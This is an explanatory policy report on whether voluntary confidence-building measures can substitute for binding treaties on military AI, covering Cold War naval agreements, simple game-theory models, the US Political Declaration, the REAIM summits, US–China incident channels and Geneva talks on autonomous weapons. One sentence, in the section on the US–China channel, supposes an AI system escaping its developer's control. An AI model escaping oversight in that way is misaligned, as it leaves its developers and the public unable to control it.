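# Can confidence-building measures replace binding international treaties on AI?

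## How confidence-building measures work and how they differ from treaties

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps by which rival states share information, talk to each other or follow agreed conduct to avoid misreading each other and starting a war by mistake. Most have no legal force. The United States and the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, and researchers have since proposed versions for military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that sixty countries have endorsed one of these, the US-led Political Declaration on military AI. Campaigners for binding treaties, whether on autonomous weapons or on the most advanced AI, answer that a voluntary step cannot restrain a state that stands to gain from ignoring it. Whether CBMs can replace treaties is a somewhat urgent question because few such treaties are in force.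 *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) points out that the United States and Russia have no nuclear arms control between them for the first time since 1972. The first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature in 2024 but has not yet entered into force.

### Four kinds of measure

A common classification of CBMs comes from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, whose four kinds appear in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank:

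- Information-sharing and communication, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile launch.
- Inspections and observers, as when officers from one side watch the other side's manoeuvres.
- "Rules of the road" for forces that meet at sea, in the air or along a border.
- Limits on military readiness and operations, for instance a cap on the size of exercises near a frontier.

CNAS distinguishes all four from arms control, in which states agree not to develop, produce, field or use a particular weapon. A CBM normally leaves arsenals as they are. The distinction is less clear for limits on readiness, because a state that accepts them gives up something it could otherwise do.

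### Legal force, coverage and verification

People who compare CBMs with treaties often conflate three properties, though an agreement can have any one of them without the others. Legal force is whether international law obliges a state to comply. Coverage is the range of actors, activities and places the rules apply to. Verification is how one party checks that another is complying.

| Agreement | Legal force | Coverage | Verification |
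| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding | US and Soviet naval ships and military aircraft on and over the high seas | No inspectors; each navy sees the other's conduct |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Binding | All development, production and stockpiling | None |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Political commitment | Large military exercises in Europe | Inspections that the host cannot refuse |
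| Council of Europe AI Convention, 2024 | Binding once in force | Public bodies and, more loosely, companies; not national defence | Follow-up among the parties, no inspections |

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, a set of rules for encounters between American and Soviet forces, is both a CBM and a binding agreement. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* lists it as number 7379 in the official American treaty series, signed and in force on 25 May 1972. It was separate from SALT I, the first Soviet–American accord on strategic nuclear arms, although the two agreements shared a political mood and the governments signed the SALT I documents a day later at the same Moscow summit. CNAS mistakenly describes it as part of SALT I and dates the negotiations from 1967. Washington proposed the talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs did the negotiating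 in two nine-day sessions, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits with keeping the matter out of the political limelight.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and is legally binding on its parties, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary states, ran a vast secret weapons programme behind a civilian front. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. An attempt to add a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. The parties instead use a confidence-building measure, under which they have exchanged yearly declarations about laboratories and unusual outbreaks since 1987, though many states do not file them.

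The AI convention's gap is in its coverage. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the convention to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention also excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet available for use. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, given the proviso about international law, but the practical result for military AI is much the same.

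The convention also does not bind anyone yet. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Eunews (2024) reported that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

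### When assurance is enough

A simple game shows why a measure without penalties can change behaviour in some cases but not others. Two rivals each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives the payoffs to one of them, using made-up numbers for illustration.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, so fear of the other side racing is the only reason to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone is worth 3, mutual racing is worth 2, and restraint while the other side races is worth 0. If a government puts the chance of restraint by the other side at q, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is the better choice whenever q is above 2/3. Anything that raises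 q above that threshold is enough, whether it is a phone call or advance notice of a military exercise.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then better whatever the rival does (5 against 4 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if it races), so a government would race even if it were certain of its rival's good intentions. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't solve it, but the prospect of getting caught can. If the rival detects cheating with probability p, and detection brings the cheater a loss L, cheating is worth 5 − pL, and restraint holds only if pL is greater than 1. With a loss of 2, detection has to be more likely than not, and with a loss of 1 or less, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

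Verification raises p, the chance of detecting cheating. Legal force may raise L, the penalty for being caught, if other states punish a broken treaty more heavily than a broken promise. But it does not raise p, and the Biological Weapons Convention was weak for that reason. CBMs mostly raise q, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint, and those with inspections also raise p. Deterrence and reassurance depend on each other. If pL is 2, cheating is worth 3 instead of 5, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but q must still exceed 2/3 for each side to show restraint. So even a verified treaty needs reassurance. Much of the disagreement over whether CBMs can replace treaties is about whether a rival sees cheating as worth 3 or 5.

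### The Cold War record

The U.S.-Soviet hotline of June 1963 is an example of an assurance game. Less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments wanted to ensure that any nuclear war would result from a deliberate decision, not an accident or misunderstanding, according to CNAS. Lyndon Johnson and Alexei Kosygin exchanged messages over the line during the Six-Day War of 1967, though no one can measure how much difference the hotline made.

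During the 1960s, Soviet and American crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over decks and rehearsed attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts how a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea in May 1968 while making passes at the carrier USS Essex. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and surveillance vessels to stay a safe distance from whatever they were watching. It banned crews from simulating attacks, launching objects towards the other side's ships, shining lights at their bridges or performing aerobatics overhead. Crews also had to use standard international signals at close quarters and give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital,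 and the two navies met every year to review them.

The evidence on how far the agreement reduced incidents is poor. Pedrozo says they fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, citing a 2009 article by a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon. Other counts are hard to reconcile with this. A 1972 study found 79 cases in six years, or about 13 a year, though Winkler (2017), in *Russian Spy Ship Off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories*, thinks this was a fraction of the total because reports often never reached higher command. Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, notes that a book by Winkler, the leading historian of the agreement, lists some 250 encounters for 1945–72 and more than 300 afterwards. But the later number includes encounters with Chinese forces, and navies had more reason to record incidents once they had a channel for complaints. Incidents also fell markedly from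 late 1968 through 1969, before there was an agreement, and rose again in 1970. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Incidents probably did fall after the agreement, but any estimate of how much is guesswork.

The outcomes of particular complaints are better evidence. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The chief of naval operations considered postponing that year's review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the American delegation flew to Moscow on schedule (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment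 at a review, "those practices stopped", and that after Soviet complaints the US Navy had changed how its aircraft flew up alongside Soviet bombers. Both sides changed their conduct in response to the other's complaints, without inspectors or sanctions.

The agreement also held up in 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War. Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. But the agreement did not prevent two Soviet warships from ramming two American ones in the Black Sea in February 1988. According to *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, the Americans were there to test Soviet territorial claims. The agreement covered conduct on the high seas, so it could not settle the two governments' dispute over whose waters these were.

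Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons why Moscow accepted rules it had turned down in 1968: fear of escalation, the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance operations, and détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s. They judge fear of escalation probably the most important. During the talks, a Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders worried about how their own young captains handled ships far from home. Both navies now had spy ships to protect and something to lose from a collision, so they were in an assurance game or something close to it.

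### Did the measures lead to treaties?

In Europe, confidence-building measures came before a major arms control treaty, and supporters can interpret that order as cause and effect. At Helsinki in 1975, thirty-five states undertook to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, and let the host decide whether to invite observers. At Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections on their own soil. Neither document was a treaty, but in 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set binding limits on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and provided for inspectors to check them.

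The timing fits a political explanation better. For more than a decade after Helsinki, parallel talks in Vienna on cutting forces in Central Europe produced nothing. Progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and it came in many areas at once. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that arms controllers look back on 1988–1998 as their "golden era", with treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons. Incidents at Sea had also grown out of a thaw. Better relations most likely produced both the stronger CBMs and the treaties. The CBMs still made a narrower contribution by giving Soviet and Western officers about three years' practice at inspecting each other's exercises before their governments signed in 1990.

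CBMs have also outlasted much of the arms control around them. The American and Russian navies were still holding their annual review of the Incidents at Sea agreement in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), and Alberque and colleagues find that agreements to give notice of missile launches have proved durable. But survival is weak evidence that these measures work, because states keep them partly because they give up so little by doing so. An agreement can also remain in force while conduct gets worse. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* argues that this happened with the Incidents at Sea agreement before and after a near-collision between the USS Chancellorsville and a Russian destroyer.

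### China, the United States and India

In 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air but had few of the detailed rules of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, and two of them stopped in its path.

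Redden and Saunders reject vague drafting as the explanation, since both states had also joined the international collision regulations, a binding treaty with clear rules for ships. China regarded American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile and illegal, and its crews made the operations dangerous to pressure the United States to stop. Reducing the danger would have meant Beijing giving up that leverage while the surveillance continued. Neither version of the game describes this well, because the two sides did not agree that mutual restraint, on the terms offered, was a good outcome. Pedrozo adds that a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009, which came from fisheries and oceanographic agencies.

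The US and Chinese governments added memoranda in 2014 on notice of major military activities and on conduct during encounters. In 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* cited the incident in arguing for a binding agreement to replace "ambiguous and voluntary" understandings, which it said would force negotiators to confront their different readings of the law of the sea. A binding agreement might do that, but the collision regulations were already binding, and China would still object to US surveillance.

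The border measures between China and India had a more mixed result. They did not prevent the 2020 clashes in the Himalayas, in which at least twenty Indian and four Chinese soldiers died. The troops fought largely hand to hand, with clubs and stones, and both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. CNAS thinks the norms behind these CBMs probably kept the death toll down. This is a reasonable inference, but it relies on a comparison with a gun battle that did not happen.

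## Confidence-building measures for military AI: what was proposed and what states adopted

Most proposals for CBMs on military AI come from a small group of American researchers. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has developed them since 2020 with Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, Casey Mahoney, and Paul Scharre. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz was also a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, when the United States launched the Political Declaration.

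The people who designed confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI do not present them as a replacement for treaties. In their CNAS study, Horowitz and Scharre call CBMs "not a panacea", a phrase Horowitz repeated in 2026. They offer the measures as ideas for further research and recommend that governments weigh them alongside traditional arms control. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney examined the conditions behind the early Cold War measures and concluded that similar ones would probably fail today unless states adapted them. They still thought talks worthwhile, because states can't be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until it has been used in combat, and talking may be a safer way to find out.

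### The proposals

The proposals address two separate dangers, the first of which is haste. A government that expects its rival to field an AI weapon first may cut its own testing short, and the rival may do the same for the same reason. CNAS proposes that governments publicly stress the need to test military AI rigorously, publish how their testing process works, and perhaps agree on common standards, all without releasing technical details of particular weapons. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other states to carry them out while keeping its own private. CNAS concedes that no one could verify or enforce a testing standard.

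The other danger is an encounter between an autonomous system and a rival's forces. A human captain can make sense of an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war". In 2021 CNAS thought that no AI system could. The best current models can interpret vague instructions, so that argument is weaker than it was, but a captain on the other side still has no way of knowing how a machine will interpret them. CNAS suggests three measures for encounters:

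- **Marking.** Paint, lights, flags or a radio signal would show how autonomous a vehicle is. The marking is a choice, not a by-product of the technology, so a state could lie. "Level of autonomy" is also a murky idea for a system with several modes, and a signal that a rival trusts but misreads could be worse than no signal.
- **Off-limits areas.** States would keep autonomous systems out of places such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or overlapping territorial claims. The riskiest places are the ones whose ownership is in dispute, and a government may fear that staying out would weaken its claim.
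- **An autonomous incidents agreement.** States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult when something goes wrong, possibly over a hotline.

The incidents agreement is the most developed of the three, and Horowitz was still proposing it in 2026. Its main model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. CNAS adds an older model, prize law, which was the set of European rules on how warships and privateers could treat other ships in wartime. The captains of these ships were out of reach of their governments for months, much as an autonomous vessel may be out of contact with its operators. Ideally, breaking the rules would be against a state's own interest. If every autonomous vessel held its fire until fired upon, no one would gain by shooting first unless they wanted a fight.

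Prize law broke down in the First World War because submarines could follow it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Rules on autonomous systems could fail in the same way if obeying them made the systems much less useful. CBMs have attracted some interest in China. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for US–China CBMs that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

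### An uncrewed ship opens fire

Suppose countries A and B have an autonomous incidents agreement, and A's uncrewed patrol ship fires on B's coastguard cutter in waters that both claim.

Under the first measure, notification, A told B in advance that it would have autonomous ships in the area, so the cutter's captain knew about them. In practice, A might have refused, because announcing patrols in waters it considers its own can look like asking B for permission.

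The next measure is rules of behaviour, which might require autonomous ships to keep their distance and hold fire unless fired on. The cutter's crew can see and film whether A's ship complied. This is the best feature of the proposal, since a treaty limiting what the software may do would require inspecting code that outsiders can't see. But if A's ship fires, B can't tell from the footage whether an operator ordered the shot, whether the software mistook a water cannon for gunfire, or whether A's other ships will do the same tomorrow.

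B then uses the consultation channel, and A replies that it was an accident, as it would whether or not that was true. Horowitz notes how hard it is to signal that something was an accident when software is involved. He treats the wider question of how states signal with AI as unresolved, and links it to a 2021 article he wrote with Kahn. A could hand over the ship's logs, but B would have to trust that no one had altered them, and genuine logs might show how the ship picks its targets.

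Openness about testing can make it harder for state A to convince state B that a shot was an accident. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that B thinks each patrol has a one in a thousand chance of a malfunction that causes a shot, and the same chance of a secret order to fire. After a shot, B would put the chance of an accident at one half. If A had already convinced B that thorough testing cut the chance of a malfunction to one in ten thousand, shots would be rarer, but after one B would put the chance of an accident at only 1 in 11.

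A denial doesn't change that estimate, because guilty and innocent governments would both issue one. A step that a guilty government would be less willing to take might change it. For example, if A withdrew all its ships of that type, and an innocent government were four times as likely as a guilty one to do so, B's estimate would rise from 9% to about 29%. But A may not be able to recall its ships in time, because some may be out of contact. Militaries want autonomy partly so that vehicles can keep working when communications fail.

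Another drawback of openness is that if state B learns from state A how to test AI weapons properly, B's weapons become more reliable and therefore more dangerous to A. CNAS does not settle whether a rival's accident-prone weapons are a greater threat than its reliable ones. Horowitz would like to find an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that keep anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, because such locks make a weapon safer without making it more effective. He admits that it is unclear how this would work.

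The agreement still gives B an alternative to shooting back. If neither government wants a war, a few hours and someone to call may be enough to avoid one, even if B never learns what happened. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Once B thinks A may be preparing to attack, a secret order becomes the more likely explanation, and the call is less useful.

### Human control of nuclear launch

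Agreement is easier to reach on nuclear launch. CNAS proposes that nuclear powers commit to leaving every launch decision to a human, which would rule out "dead hand" systems that retaliate automatically. Most governments willing to sign already intend to do this, because they fear errors in their own systems. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction.

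In terms of the earlier game, restraint is the better choice here whatever the rival does, so neither reassurance nor verification is essential. CNAS argues that a rival's cheating would leave the other signatories little worse off. They would be exposed to an accident in the cheater's system, just as they would be without an agreement.

Governments have gone furthest on human control of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made a joint statement on the subject in July 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) reports that this pledge took a year of difficult diplomacy and that no follow-on talks had taken place by May 2026. It proposes that experts from both sides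 work out what the pledge means in practice.

The Biden–Xi pledge covers the decision to launch, but AI could still produce the warning on which a president has minutes to act. A human can make the final decision and still add very little if they rely too heavily on the warning. Horowitz describes experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

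The states most likely to refuse a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons are those that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. Such a government may fear that an attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, and an automatic response would remove the attacker's incentive to try. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose. CNAS acknowledges that banning such systems could make war more likely by giving a frightened government more reason to strike first or to launch on a false alarm. So far, the states that have promised human control are mostly those with the least reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than states with secure arsenals, and Russia is not among the four countries he lists as having made a pledge.

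CNAS also proposes a ban on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other reusable platforms that carry nuclear weapons. It knew of no state that deployed one in 2021, and states find it easier to give up a weapon they don't yet have. The ban would exempt one-way weapons such as missiles and torpedoes, so it might not cover Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear underwater drone, which Horowitz considers more a torpedo than a platform.

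Horowitz notes that in 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert group, proposed legally binding limits, not just pledges, on AI in nuclear command and control.

### The Political Declaration

The main agreement on military AI in general, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lists ten measures. Five are about people and organisations. States should adopt its principles throughout their armed forces, take steps such as legal reviews to keep AI within international law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, ensure that personnel take appropriate care, and train users to understand a system's limits. The other five are about the systems. States should minimise unintended bias, develop AI in ways that their own defence staff can audit, give each system a well-defined use,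 test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

All ten measures are domestic. The Declaration has no rules for encounters, no advance notice of deployments, no markings, no hotline and nothing on nuclear launch. The closest it comes to openness between rivals is an undertaking to release "appropriate information" about how each state carries out the measures. The Declaration sets no deadline or common format for this, and each state decides what is appropriate. No one checks compliance, and states face no penalty for ignoring the text.

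The Declaration may still affect conduct inside a government. CNAS argues that officials who want more testing can cite a public commitment in disputes with colleagues. Reassuring rivals is harder because the main ones, China and Russia, have not endorsed the Declaration. Its supporters are mostly American allies and partners, who already had little fear of each other's weapons.

Forty-seven states had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023. Horowitz put the number at sixty in spring 2026, while CNAS counted 55 that May, including the United States. The Declaration now appears to be dormant, and the Trump administration has shown less interest in it. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States was stepping back from leadership on these issues, and they described the Declaration's work helping other states build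 expertise as "previously done". In May, however, CNAS still treated the Declaration's principles as American policy and urged Trump to refresh them with Xi.

NATO's members had adopted six similar principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. These principles cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, human control and bias, and they are also not legally binding.

### The REAIM summits

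Middle powers have led the REAIM summits, which began in the Netherlands in 2023. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document that governments can endorse.

| Summit | Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35, later 39 | No | No |

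At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the joint declaration on military use of AI, while the US and China opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) later counted 39 endorsers, with Russia and Israel also absent.

One explanation for the drop is political tension between Washington and its European allies, which delegates told reporters had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. Horowitz and Kahn agree that states unsure of their future relations with the United States find it hard to commit to principles Washington might oppose.

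The other explanation for the absences is that the document was more specific than its predecessors. It contained 20 principles and, among other things, encouraged states to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also links the absences to the document's greater specificity, although governments gave no official reasons.

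Both explanations are probably right, but three summits are too few to separate their effects. China's refusal in 2024 came before Trump returned to office, so the change of administration can't explain all of the decline. If more specific commitments do drive states away, the sixty endorsements of 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of how many governments would accept real constraints.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between adopting responsible limits and fearing that they would hold themselves back while their adversaries did not. That description fits limits on weapons better than it fits most of the summit declarations, which largely call for testing, training and clear chains of command that militaries want anyway. Where the dilemma does apply, declarations won't be enough, because they offer only reassurance.

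### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI".

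Neither government has said publicly what would trigger the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it and what each side would have to tell the other. As late as 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

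The Treasury has led the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel in the meetings before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes that month's AI talks as part of trade consultations. By contrast, the two navies ran the Incidents at Sea agreement themselves. Bessent has spoken of each side promptly warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings might cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control, but it is not clear that they would cover an uncrewed ship firing on a cutter.

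The ship would fit better under a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed in September to sign one, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

The AI dialogue was due to meet in November. Bessent said beforehand that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but there is no public sign that the dialogue held a session. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

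After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024, but the news reports are based on what Bessent told CNBC. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Its scope is also uncertain, because Bessent referred both to military decisions in general and to major military actions. The agreement would cover the uncrewed ship's shot at the cutter if it applies to all military decisions, but might not if it applies only to major actions.

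## Autonomous weapons: the dispute over a binding treaty

Bessent did not explain what it means for a human to be "involved" in a military decision. States have argued over much the same question since 2014 at meetings in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN convention with 128 member states. Members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies had used it, and 111 states had joined by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article based on the conference documents.

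Supporters of a treaty want a similar protocol for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. These supporters have less time than the laser negotiators had. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale.

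### What treaty supporters want

Many of them start from a 2021 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The proposal would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed two bans. The first would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. International humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit can do neither. The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. A sensor can match a shape or a heat signature, but whether someone is fighting, wounded or surrendering depends on context and can change in seconds.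 The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting machines make the decision to kill.

Other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, would remain legal. The ICRC would limit what they may target and where, for how long and on what scale they may be used, and would require a human who can step in and switch them off.

In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. During the November 2026 conference the ICRC warned again, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states had to act to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

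Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argue that voluntary measures leave each government free to set its own standard and drop it when its priorities change. The Political Declaration's decline after a change of president in Washington supports this argument. The two organizations argue that a treaty would hold every party to the same standard, and they hope it would create a stigma around the weapons that would influence even states that did not join. Stop Killer Robots (2026) said in August that states already had a text to negotiate from. The coalition called any mandate for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

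Compliance with a binding treaty would be hard to verify. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval. The treaty's legal force would therefore matter mainly within governments that intend to obey it, where military lawyers could reject weapons that violate it.

Smaller states have done much of the diplomatic work toward a treaty. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September. Austria led the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons later that year, then hosted an international conference in Vienna in April 2024. These governments value the General Assembly because it decides by majority vote, while the CCW requires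 consensus.

### The American case against a treaty

In December 2021 an American delegate, Joshua Dorosin, told the CCW that the best way forward was a "non-binding code of conduct". The United States still held that view in a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised by 日本時事新聞. The United States argued that no one had shown a need for new legal limits, since humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. States could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. American officials have also argued that states don't agree on what they would be regulating, and that voluntary standards can reach further than a treaty.

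The argument about definitions has weakened. A UN transcript records that the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither the United States nor Russia blocked it. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The group also agreed that states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and guard against excessive trust in machines. But it did not agree on what to ban. The ICRC complained that the report largely restated general principles and dropped a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons.

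Voluntary measures can be agreed faster than a treaty, but not always. Dozens of states endorsed the Political Declaration within months, while states at the CCW have been talking for over a decade. But the American plan for the CCW would not have produced even the first version of a non-binding text until the end of 2029. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Much of the delay at the CCW comes from the need for consensus, which slows a voluntary text too. Once agreed, a protocol would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it.

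### Reach and the Maven system

The Declaration has no obvious advantage over a treaty in the number of states that join, because China and Russia have stayed out of it, just as some major powers would probably stay out of a treaty. It does have an advantage in the range of technology it covers, as the American war against Iran in 2026 showed.

Maven, a system built by Palantir, helps American forces find targets and plan strikes. Hiebert writes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, citing the Wall Street Journal and Axios, that Maven used Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield simulations. The Guardian reported more than 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds.

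Maven falls outside the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon if a person chooses each target and the time of the attack from its suggestions. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons while Claude was being used in Maven. The Political Declaration, by contrast, covers military AI in general, so its provisions on testing, training and appropriate care apply to software that advises a human.

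Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

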